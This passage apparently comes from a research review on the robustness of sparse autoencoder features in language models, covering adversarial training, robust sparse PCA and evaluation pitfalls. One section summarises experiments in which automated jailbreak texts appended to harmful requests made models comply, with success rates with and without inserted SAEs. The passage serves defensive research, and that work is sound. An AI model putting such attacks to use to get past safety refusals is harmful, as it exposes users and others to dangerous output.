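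A small $\epsilon$ may not help with real edits, though. The global margin penalty raised the average gap at the cutoff only from 0.024 to 0.060. In the SAE without the penalty, features with margins between 0.88 and 1.31 dropped out on 45% of paraphrases, and the rate fell below 10% only for margins above 2.1. These rates are probably overcounts, but even so, protecting every active feature by its margin alone would take a gap at least ten times as wide as the 0.060 gap, which had already ruined the reconstruction.

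One way to ask for less is to change the set of allowed shifts. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the shifts that paraphrases cause, the inner step can consider only those with $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\le\epsilon^2$. Long shifts are then allowed only in directions in which paraphrases often move the activation. The same derivation gives an extra margin of

$$\epsilon\sqrt{(w_i-w_j)^\top\Sigma\,(w_i-w_j)} = \epsilon\rho_i,$$

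where $\rho_i$ is the spread of the change in the lead, from the earlier formula for dropouts. If that change is normal with mean zero, a feature with exactly this margin falls behind the given competitor with probability $\Phi(-\epsilon)$, or 2.3% at $\epsilon=2$. This version requires paraphrases to estimate $\Sigma$, but it lets an encoder meet the requirement by avoiding the directions that rewording disturbs.

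### Robust sparse PCA

Worst-case training turns into a penalty in a simpler relative of the SAE too. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses each data point into a few linear components and rebuilds it from them. Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, add a worst-case shift $r$ to the compressed representation. In SAE notation, their objective is

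$$\min_{W,D}\ \sum_h\ \max_{r\in\Omega}\ \|h-D(Wh+r)\|^2 \qquad\text{subject to } D^\top D=I.$$

The set $\Omega$ limits each component's shift to $|r_j|\le\epsilon_j\|w_j\|_1$, the furthest component $j$ can move when no input coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon_j$.

The inner step again has a closed form:

1. The decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one. The squared error therefore splits into a part that no code can remove, $\|h-DD^\top h\|^2$, and one term $(w_j\cdot h-d_j\cdot h+r_j)^2$ for each component.
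2. Each $r_j$ appears in only one term, so the maximisation can treat every component separately.
3. The worst $r_j$ has the largest allowed size and the same sign as $w_j\cdot h-d_j\cdot h$.

The result is

$$\|h-DD^\top h\|^2+\sum_j\big(|w_j\cdot h-d_j\cdot h|+\epsilon_j\|w_j\|_1\big)^2.$$

The sum of absolute weights now acts as a penalty inside the square and drives many weights to zero. This makes the weights sparse rather than the codes, so each component depends on only a few input variables.

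Shifting the input is equivalent to shifting the compressed representation only when there is one component. When there are several, an input shift moves them all together, while $\Omega$ lets each move to its own worst value, so $\Omega$ includes combinations that no input shift can produce. The activation search for an SAE has the same weakness compared with the text search, because it can reach activations that no text produces.

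Vävinggren and colleagues prove that, with the decoder fixed, the best encoder row is zero when the radius of the allowed shift exceeds a certain limit, so the component does not depend on the data at all. In their experiments they set the radius to that limit times $\sqrt{\ln(d)/n}$, where $d$ is the number of input variables and $n$ the number of data points.

They tested the method on 504 lines of wheat with 55,067 genetic markers each, using 25 components. At that size, their rule sets the radius to roughly a sixth of the limit. They describe the reconstruction error on held-out wheat as "on par with the baseline methods" and the components as sparser, but they show both results only as graphs and didn't tune the sparse baselines. Their stated goal is sparsity, not resistance to corrupted data, and they didn't test whether the compressed representations stay stable when the inputs change.

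PCA's good reconstruction may not carry over to SAEs. An SAE has more features than dimensions, so its decoder directions can't all be perpendicular. This means the error doesn't split into separate terms, and the simple formula for the inner step, finding the worst-case perturbation, no longer applies. SAE features also switch on and off at a cutoff, unlike PCA components.

### What a search over texts would cost

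When the search is over texts, the language model produces every shift in the activations, so the SAE never trains on an activation that no input could cause. Another, more practical reason to search over texts, given by Li and colleagues, is that an attacker can change a prompt much more easily than a model's internal activations.

Their settings give a rough estimate of the compute required. To disturb a whole code, they evaluated 200 candidate texts per round for 10 rounds, or for 30 rounds when the code had to resemble that of a particular unrelated text. Each edited position therefore took 2,000 or 6,000 model evaluations. They repeated the search for every position, so a 15-token prompt with one possible addition at the end would need 32,000 or 96,000 evaluations. Ordinary SAE training needs one forward pass per text, which yields an activation for every token.

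The main GPT-2 runs of Huang and colleagues used 10 million activations from 64-token passages, which took about 156,000 forward passes. Searching once for the most damaging edit at one position in each passage would add 310 to 940 million evaluations. Ordinary training can also store and reuse activations, whereas the most damaging edit changes as the SAE learns.

Even this search may not find the worst edit. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on one GPU and expect that more memory or more rounds would produce stronger attacks, so an SAE trained against a weak search could remain vulnerable to those attacks.

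The search also needs to exclude perturbations that change the input's meaning. Training an SAE to return the same code for "Office Depot" and "Office UITableView" would make it miss a real difference.

Restricting the search to synonyms would address the problem of edits changing the text's meaning and avoid most of the computation. Picking the most damaging of 50 synonym versions, the number Li and colleagues used in their test of ordinary edits, takes 40 to 120 times fewer evaluations than their search at a single position. The language model would have to process the candidates only once, because they don't depend on the SAE. Each training step could then use the stored activations to find the version that currently changes the SAE's code most, and train on it. This would be a harder form of paired training, but it wouldn't directly protect against edits missing from the list.

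### The precedent in saliency maps

The closest precedent comes from image classifiers. A saliency map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the classifier's output, and a nearly invisible change to the image can rearrange the map without changing the prediction. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to prevent this. Their method uses integrated gradients, which divide the change in the loss between two images among the pixels. One version of the objective is

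$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $x'$ is a slightly altered image and $\mathrm{IG}$ lists the pixels' contributions. Summing absolute values prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. Without the absolute values, and with $\lambda=1$, the objective becomes ordinary adversarial training for correct predictions. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020), a follow-up, likewise treats stable maps as an extension of robust prediction.

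Chen and colleagues measured how many of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 under attack, using photographs of 17 kinds of flower.

| Training | Pixels kept under attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1% | 86.8% |
| Robust predictions only | 55.9% | 83.8% |
| Robust maps | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Robust maps and predictions | 66.3% | 82.4% |

The most stable maps came with a drop in accuracy of 4.4 percentage points, or six of the 136 test images. Training for robust predictions, without any term for the map, achieved about four fifths of the gain in stability.

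Judging roughly from the settings for the flower images, each training step needed about 85 gradient calculations per image, compared with one in ordinary training. For handwritten digits it needed about 450, and training ran for four times as many steps. The optimisation also worked poorly. On the digits, the map term was still 10 to 20 times the ordinary loss when training stopped. Chen and colleagues suspect that unstable second derivatives in deep networks were part of the cause. The closed form for an SAE's scores avoids that problem.

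The accuracy figures are a poor guide to how much an SAE would lose from robustness training, because this method retrains the classifier that the maps explain. An SAE has to learn to resist perturbations while the underlying model stays frozen, and the loss appears as worse reconstruction.

Among published SAE methods, the masking used by Narayanaswamy and colleagues similarly trains on altered texts, but it replaces words at random rather than searching for the most damaging replacements. The missing experiment would train otherwise identical SAEs on random and worst-case shifts of the same length, then compare their codes on edited texts not used to train either one. If both SAEs kept the same number of features after the edits, at the same explained variance, the worst-case search would not be worth the extra compute.

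## Making the underlying model more robust

The SAE methods so far keep the language model frozen and try to make the SAE less sensitive to shifts in the model's activations. Another approach leaves the SAE's loss unchanged and trains the model to be less sensitive to small changes in its input, so that smaller shifts reach the SAE. In tests on an image classifier and on GPT-2, SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately, so robustness and reconstruction can improve together, but the model's own performance declines. Neither test measured whether an SAE's codes change less between an input and its edited version when the model is more robust, so there is still no direct evidence that the features become steadier.

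### What a robust model could change

The usual method is adversarial training, which applies the worst-case training described in the last section to the model's own loss. This reduces how far a perturbation shifts the activation. It could also leave fewer latents near the SAE's cutoff, if the robust model represents fewer overlapping features.

But adversarial training rewards stable outputs, even if the activations the SAE reads are unstable. A perturbation could still shift those activations, with later layers cancelling the shift before it reaches the output. How much adversarial training could help also depends on how much of the feature turnover starts in the model, which Li and colleagues couldn't determine with their classifiers.

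### Better reconstruction in image classifiers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) compares four versions of the image classifier ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet against attacks of a different strength (0, 1, 3 or 5). Gorton and Lewis trained separate SAEs on each version, including TopK SAEs with $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32. At the same sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust classifiers' activations more accurately. Smaller activations don't explain the result, because they had rescaled each classifier's activations by their own mean and standard deviation.

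Their explanation is superposition. When features overlap, an attacker can shift many of them slightly, and the effects add up. If a target feature overlaps 100 others by 0.03 each, raising all 100 by 0.1 raises the target's apparent value by 0.3. Representing fewer features can make a model more robust to this, and it also leaves the SAE with less to reconstruct.

In toy networks that squeeze 100 known features into 20 dimensions, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one closely examined pair of networks, the robust one had half as much interference between features as the other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported a similar reduction, but eliminating superposition required training against attacks whose norm was 80% of the input's.

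The evidence from ResNet18 is less direct because nobody knows the model's true features. Gorton and Lewis treat SAE error as a proxy for superposition and say they can't think of anything besides reduced superposition that would lower it. But robust training might also lower the error by concentrating the activations in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however many features they contain.

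Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They trained SAEs on image classifiers and calculated each feature's share of the total activation, $p_i$. Their count of "effective features" is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

which equals the number of features when all have equal shares and is lower when a few dominate. Adversarial training up to doubled this count in networks that had only two classes to tell apart, and cut it by up to 60% in networks with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in deep ones.

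Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defence, while one without it drops some. That could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes are much harder to learn than CIFAR-10's ten. Language modelling is also hard, so language models seem more likely to drop features, but Bereska and colleagues didn't test this.

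Gorton and Lewis came closest to measuring changes in the code when they counted active features on attacked images. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, so at least 64% of the features active on the attacked images were new. They didn't test whether this change differs between more and less robust classifiers, which is what matters here.

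### What robust training removes

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) gave an earlier and different account of what adversarial training does. They studied a two-layer ReLU network that classifies inputs made from a few directions out of a large set. They proved that ordinary training leaves a small, unwanted "dense mixture" of very many of those directions in each neuron's weights.

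Ordinary inputs barely activate this mixture, because each contains only a few directions. Suppose there are 10,000 perpendicular directions and the mixture weights them all equally. An input of length 1 made from 25 of them, with random signs, typically has a dot product of about 0.01 with the mixture. An attacker who shifts the input by 0.1 along the mixture changes that dot product by 0.1, ten times its typical size. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves most of each neuron's weights unchanged.

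Allen-Zhu and Li also saw this pattern in deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary ResNet-34 networks classified over 80% of clean images correctly but none under attack. After adversarial training, they classified over 65% of clean images and over 42% of attacked ones correctly, and most neurons' weights still pointed in similar directions to before.

The directions in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof are perpendicular, so the network is vulnerable even though the features in its data don't overlap. This is consistent with *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but doesn't claim that it is necessary. Purification might also help an SAE, since a small shift could no longer activate many neurons through the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't train SAEs, so this is a guess.

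*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reports that adversarial training removed features from a toy network, contrary to the claim that it neither adds nor removes them. The network had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, whose values were a thirtieth as large. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

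The design made this outcome likely. By a rough calculation from the settings, the attack was more than four times as long as the largest value a weak feature could take. Even so, the result points to a risk for interpretability. Training an SAE on noisy inputs can also suppress weak features, but their absence increases the reconstruction error. If the model itself drops a feature, the SAE no longer has that feature to reconstruct, and its explained variance may even improve.

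### A controlled test on GPT-2

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) provides the best evidence from a language model. Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens in the same order. The first copy used the ordinary loss. The second gave half the weight to its loss under an attack, which used a ten-step search to shift the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) by up to 10% of their average length. After training, the same kind of attack raised the first copy's loss by 1.64 and the second's by 0.36.

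Elimadi then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 12,288 features and an L0 of 32 on both copies. Over three SAE seeds, the squared error averaged 1.160 for the ordinary copy and 1.129 for the robust one, a reduction of 2.65%. The gap was about 12% when the error was measured on activations rescaled to the same length. On a second training corpus, the error fell from 1.089 to 1.077.

SAE reconstruction error was only loosely related to robustness. Two other robust copies resisted the attack almost equally well, with loss increases of 0.494 and 0.495, yet their SAE errors differed by 0.019, compared with a difference of 0.027 between the ordinary copy and the most robust one. The robust copies' activations also had more of their variance in fewer directions. Elimadi offers this as evidence that the simplification isn't an artifact of the SAEs, but it also supports the alternative to Gorton and Lewis's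 explanation.

Elimadi also tested whether the robust copy was easier to reverse-engineer. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Elimadi looked for a small set of the model's internal connections, called a circuit, that could do the task alone. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers.

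| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary copy | Connections, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy's circuit was smaller only when it had to recover nearly all of the performance. The sizes are approximate because Elimadi tried only a fixed list of sizes, each roughly double the last, on one set of 200 prompts. But the pattern at 90% and 95% recovery also held for the other robust copies and for the second corpus. So better SAE reconstruction doesn't guarantee a simpler mechanism at every level of detail.

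The robust copy was almost as accurate as the ordinary one on the name task (99.4% versus 99.6%). But on a task that requires naming a year later than a given one, it scored 0.442, compared with 0.671 for the ordinary one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores on this task generally fell as robustness rose.

Elimadi didn't test whether the SAE codes stayed the same under perturbation. The training attack also shifts embeddings in ways that no change of words could produce exactly, so a model that resists it may still react strongly to a paraphrase.

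### Training the model to be easier to explain

A more direct option is to add the SAE's loss to the model's own training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{model} + \sum_l \lambda_l\left(\frac{\|h_l-\hat h_l\|^2}{\|h_l\|^2} + S(z_l)\right),$$

where $l$ runs over the layers with an SAE. Dividing by the squared length stops the model from lowering the error simply by shrinking its activations. In a small experiment with a four-layer model trained on Shakespeare, a version of this idea let newly trained SAEs fit most layers better at the same sparsity, without harming the model's predictions. However, like the ordinary SAE loss, the added term never compares a text with an edited version. It trains the model to have activations that are easy to reconstruct, which may or may not be steady.

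Saliency maps are another precedent, and here the explanations did become steadier. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) used adversarial training to improve maps made from a classifier's gradients. If the loss has gradient $g$ and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the worst change raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. Training against it therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the map and makes it sparser. Other limits on the attack produce other penalties, including an elastic net.

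Gong and colleagues attacked the resulting maps and found they changed much less than those of an ordinary classifier. Accuracy on a ten-class image set was 89.0% with ordinary training, about 87% with a mild elastic net and 78.9% with the strongest L1 version. The experiment includes the before-and-after comparison that the SAE studies lack, although these maps aren't SAE codes.

### Putting an SAE inside the model

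An SAE can also make a model's output more robust without retraining. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted standard SAEs into language models, so the later layers received the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the activation $h$. They then tested the models against automated attacks that add text to a harmful request to make the model comply.

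On Gemma 2 9B, attack texts found using the ordinary model worked on that model 77.3% of the time. With an SAE inserted, such texts worked 0.9% of the time at an L0 of 11, 14.4% at 68 and 21.2% at 310, so attacks transferred less well when the SAE was sparser. Attackers did better when they could search against the SAE version itself. Averaged over six models, they then succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 59% for attacks on the ordinary models.

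Part of this protection may come from the SAE making the model's answers worse. In tests with ready-made attack prompts, a classifier judged 16% of answers harmful with the SAE and 23% without it, but 96 to 97% of answers contained no refusal in either case. The effects also varied with the model and the layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, inserting an SAE raised the success rate of plain harmful requests, with no attack text, from 18.8% to 26.1%. On Gemma 2 9B, 51.4% of transferred attacks still succeeded with an SAE at layer 35.

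These results are consistent with the evidence that SAE features are fragile. The later layers receive only the sum of the active features, and the set of active features can change while the sum stays nearly the same, as in the second toy SAE. A model running on such a reconstruction would behave almost as before, even though a person reading the features would see a different set. A very sparse SAE also discards much of the activation, possibly including the part an attack relies on. This can protect the output without making the remaining features more stable.

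Saiyed and colleagues compared the feature lists of different attack texts, not those of a text and its edited version. Attack texts shared 36% of their combined top features with one another and only 9% with random text. The researchers take this as a sign that attacks use a common set of features. But random texts shared 33% with one another, so the overlap among attacks is hardly unusual.

### Explaining a different model

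Auditors usually can't retrain the model they study. They may lack access to the weights or the computing power, and their task is normally to explain the model people use. A robust copy might give cleaner features, but they would describe the copy rather than the model in use. In Elimadi's GPT-2 study, the two copies did the name task almost equally well, but the circuits needed to recover 95% of their performance differed eightfold in size. An explanation of one could therefore be wrong about the other, and a problem that depends on a weak feature could disappear from the copy but remain in the original.

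Inserting an SAE also changes the model, but it helps interpretation because later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction from that point, so the unexplained part of the activation cannot influence them. This holds only while the SAE stays in place, and the model has to run on an imperfect reconstruction.

The objection is weaker for developers, who can make a model more robust before releasing it and then interpret the released version. They would have to accept any loss of ability in that version, and they would still need to check that the SAE's features had become more stable.

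## Testing a claimed gain and pricing the lost reconstruction

A higher sensitivity score can mean that a feature responds to its concept across more rewordings, or only that it fires more often. Telling these apart requires unrelated texts as a control. The drop in reconstruction quality from training for robustness is also hard to interpret. An SAE can explain over 99.9% of the variance and still miss a third of the variance outside one dominant direction, and a dictionary of wrong features can reconstruct better than the right one. The rise in the model's own prediction loss is a better measure of what is lost, though it doesn't show that the features are correct either.

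### Steady but unselective features

A feature that fires on every text has perfect sensitivity but carries no information. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Huang and colleagues, features active on at least half of all activations had sensitivities of 0.956 to 0.998. Some of these features may track something useful, but features that common would often fire on an unrelated text too. Testing with unrelated texts changed the assessment of their own method, because most of its gain also appeared on mismatched paraphrases. Tian and colleagues also used unrelated texts, but to check their human raters rather than to test whether the features stayed inactive.

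In a hypothetical example, a feature fires on 200 texts about medicine doses. A tester paraphrases each text and collects another 200 texts on other subjects.

| | Ordinary SAE | "Robust" SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the paraphrase | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Fires on an unrelated text | 10 of 200 (5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

Sensitivity rises by 15 points, but specificity, the share of unrelated texts on which the feature does not activate, falls from 95% to 75%. Suppose someone uses the feature to monitor 10,000 messages, of which 100 concern doses. At these rates, the ordinary SAE flags 555 messages, 60 of them correctly. The robust one flags 2,550, 75 of them correctly, so the share of correct alerts drops from 11% to 3%.

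The ordinary SAE could also catch more paraphrases if the tester lowered the feature's cutoff. A fair comparison would lower the cutoff until the ordinary SAE's feature also fires on 25% of unrelated texts. If that feature then fires on 80% of the paraphrases, the special training has made the feature worse.

### A short protocol

1. Train the ordinary and modified SAEs on the same activations, with the same width and the same measured L0. Use several L0 values and at least three seeds, preferably five.
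2. Choose all settings on one set of source texts and report results on another.
3. Measure how often features fire on paraphrases and on unrelated texts, and compare the SAEs at equal firing rates on the unrelated texts.
4. Add kinds of edit that training did not use, such as typos or extra context for an SAE trained on paraphrases. Include negations and changed numbers, after which some features ought to change.
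5. Search for damaging edits against each finished SAE, with the same search budget.
6. Record how far each edit moved the activation, and report the reconstruction cost and the share of live features.

Comparing autoencoders at equal L0 matters because changing L0 alone can produce gains as large as those researchers report. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, changing $k$ affected rare-feature sensitivity more than their training method did. A penalty that lowers L0 as a side effect could therefore be mistaken for a robustness method.

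Generating new attacks against the modified SAE matters because an input edit that damages the ordinary SAE may miss the modified one's weak points. Saiyed and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with inserted SAEs.

Repeating training with different seeds shows how much of a difference is due to luck. Over five seeds, the held-out gain in Huang and colleagues' experiment was nearly seven times its standard error, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. The main doubt is about the gain's specificity. Many SAE comparisons are much less secure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them on SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite. For nine of the scores, the best variant was different for every seed.

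### Should the features change when the activation does?

A gain that passes all of these tests can still make the SAE less faithful. An SAE is meant to describe the model's activation, so if rewording a text changes the activation, the description should change too. Suppose a model refuses a blunt request but complies with a polite one. Someone investigating why would want to see the difference in the features, but an SAE trained to give both requests the same code could hide it. This concern is greatest for paired training, because whoever supplies the pairs decides in advance which differences the SAE should ignore.

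The reply is that some shifts don't affect what the model does. If the later layers respond the same way to both activations, a large change in the code exaggerates a difference that doesn't matter. This is true of the second toy SAE if its two near-duplicate directions have the same effect downstream. But the reply works only for harmless shifts, and a paraphrase that preserves meaning for a human reader can still change the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the features that drop out are lost concepts.

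An intervention could separate the cases, by checking whether the feature still has its causal effect on the paraphrase:

1. On the original text, subtract the feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the activation. Leave everything else in place, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and record how the model's predictions change.
2. If the feature is still active on the paraphrase, do the same there. If it has dropped out, reset the activation's component along $d_i$ to its average on unrelated texts.
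3. Repeat both steps with random directions and changes of the same size, as a control.

| | Effect persists on the paraphrase | Effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Feature dropped out | The SAE missed something the model still uses | The SAE reported a real change |
| Feature stayed active | The steadiness is genuine | The SAE hid a real change |

Good robustness training would move cases from the top left to the bottom left without adding any to the bottom right. Features with no measurable effect on the original text don't fit in the table, and there may be many of them.

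Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran an experiment with a control that would be useful in such a test. They took sentences that call for "is" or "are" and replaced the values of five features with those from a version whose subject had changed between singular and plural. They counted an edit as successful only if it made the model switch verbs and copying values from a version in which a different noun had changed did not. A robustness test could copy values from a text with a changed meaning for the edit and from a paraphrase for the control.

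Choosing from the 50 features whose removal did the most damage gave a success rate of 65% on Gemma 2 2B but zero on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B. After Delisle and Tan excluded a small group of misleading features from the ranking, the rate rose to 9% on GPT-2, 32% on Pythia-1.4B and 4% on Qwen 2.5 7B. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing, at least with so few features.

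### One direction can dominate explained variance

The misleading features come from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, 70 to 99.9% of the activations' variance lay along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which raises explained variance no matter how badly they reconstruct the rest.

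If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and its own error is negligible, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1-w}.$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, $w$ is 99.888%. The SAEs left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but that is 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If a robustness method raised this 33% to 43%, the reported explained variance would fall by about 0.01 percentage points.

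Comparing two SAEs by the ratio of their squared errors avoids most of the problem. Less than 0.3% of the squared error lay along the dominant direction, so the same change would appear as an increase of about 30%. By this standard, the added error of just under 1% in Huang and colleagues' experiment is probably as small as it looks.

The size of this distortion varies among publicly released SAEs. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically only 2 to 5% higher than the overall unexplained share, but for Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as high. Rescaling each activation before training, as OpenAI did, removes much of the distortion.

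Massive activations also complicate the causal test. Several features can jointly reconstruct the dominant direction while their other components cancel out. Removing one of them breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, whatever concept the feature seems to represent. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The test should exclude features that point partly along this direction.

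### Good reconstruction from partly random features

Even when explained variance isn't distorted, a high value doesn't mean that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions that had some weights fixed at random values. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature to detect a concept. Editing measures how well changes to the features alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

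| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The first two SAEs also had nearly the same automated interpretability score, at 0.90 and 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that current measures can't be used to confirm that features are meaningful.

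It is too strong to say that the baselines match the fully trained SAE. Across three model layers and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline. It was also significantly better at probing in 21 of them and at editing in 20.

The best baseline is also less random than its description suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37° and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to where it began. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the directions can still learn a lot under this limit. The fully fixed baselines are cleaner tests, and they reconstruct much worse.

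An experiment with artificial data gives stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three types recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. Packing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions makes this a harsh test, but the gap between TopK and the others did not show up in explained variance.

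### When wrong features reconstruct better

Reconstruction can even favour the wrong features. Suppose concept B only ever appears together with concept A, their directions are perpendicular, and an SAE may use only one feature per activation. If the SAE has one correct feature for each concept, it has to omit either A or B whenever both appear. If it replaces the B feature with one that points halfway between A and B, it can perfectly reconstruct both A alone and A with B (when the two have equal strength), but it no longer has a feature for B alone.

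*Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 are active on average and many tend to appear together or apart. With L0 set to 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the correct features. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction loss, so training moves away from it. The trained SAE found the true features at an L0 of 11 but mixed some of them again at 18.

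A robustness objective that worsens reconstruction could therefore be bringing the features closer to the correct ones. The reconstruction error alone isn't enough to determine whether it is.

The argument also weakens the case for lowering $k$, the simplest way to make features steadier. If $k$ falls below the number of concepts present, the steadier features may be mixtures of concepts. Nobody knows the right number for a language model. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Huang and colleagues' values of 32 to 128 might also be too low, though they used a smaller model. Comparing two SAEs at the same L0 is fair, but that L0 could be wrong for both, so the protocol includes several values.

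### Benchmarks as an alternative price

If reconstruction is a poor guide, the obvious alternative is to check whether robustness training harms an SAE's benchmark scores. Chanin's audit found serious faults in two SAEBench measures:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears after the tester removes the features most associated with gender.
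- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the features most important to one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more this harms the classifier for that class than the classifiers for others.

Chanin first scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, TPP averaged 0.094, but two scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features removed, SCR averaged 0.351, and the required difference was 0.086. In a second test, both measures fell during training when 500 features were removed, as if training made the SAE worse.

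The third test used artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and checked whether the benchmark scores rose with the similarity between the learned and true features. With the standard setting of 10 removed features, TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 with that similarity. SCR did better at 0.65, but a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64. Chanin recommends against using either measure. Both were among the five measures in Narayanaswamy and colleagues' masking study, where the largest gain was on SCR.

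Probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAE was large enough to represent. Probing on 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable benchmark overall. But only seven of 34 scores could tell the four similar Matryoshka variants apart better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error is at least precise, which is a good reason to keep reporting it.

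### The rise in the model's own loss

Another way to price lost reconstruction is to put the SAE's output back into the model. The tester replaces the activation $h$ with $\hat h$, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token:

$$\Delta = \text{loss with } \hat h - \text{loss with } h.$$

An error that doesn't change the output of the later layers adds nothing to $\Delta$, but even a small error in an important direction can add a lot. The measure therefore accounts for the point made in reply to the faithfulness objection, that some differences in the activation don't affect the model's output.

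In Delisle and Tan's results, explained variance was a poor guide to the increase in loss. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance on Qwen 2.5 7B and 95.3% on Gemma 2 2B, but the Qwen SAE raised the loss by 0.115 nats per token and the Gemma SAE by only 0.089. (A nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms, and an increase of 0.115 nats is a 12% rise in perplexity.) When they removed the dominant direction before training on Qwen and added it back afterwards, explained variance rose by only about 0.01 percentage points, but the increase in loss fell by 44%, to 0.065 nats.

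A low $\Delta$ doesn't show that the features are right, because $\Delta$ depends only on their sum. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with decoders kept near their random starting values came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on this measure, and sometimes beat them. $\Delta$ also doesn't reveal a swap between near-duplicate features, because the swap leaves the sum almost unchanged.

The average can also hide the effect of dropping a rare concept. If an SAE drops a concept that appears in one token out of 1,000, and this raises the loss on those tokens by 1 nat, $\Delta$ grows by only 0.001. To check a particular concept, a tester should measure the loss on texts that contain it, before and after the edits used to test robustness. If $\Delta$ rises much more on the edited texts than on the originals, the SAE may be keeping its features steady by failing to encode changes that the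 model uses.
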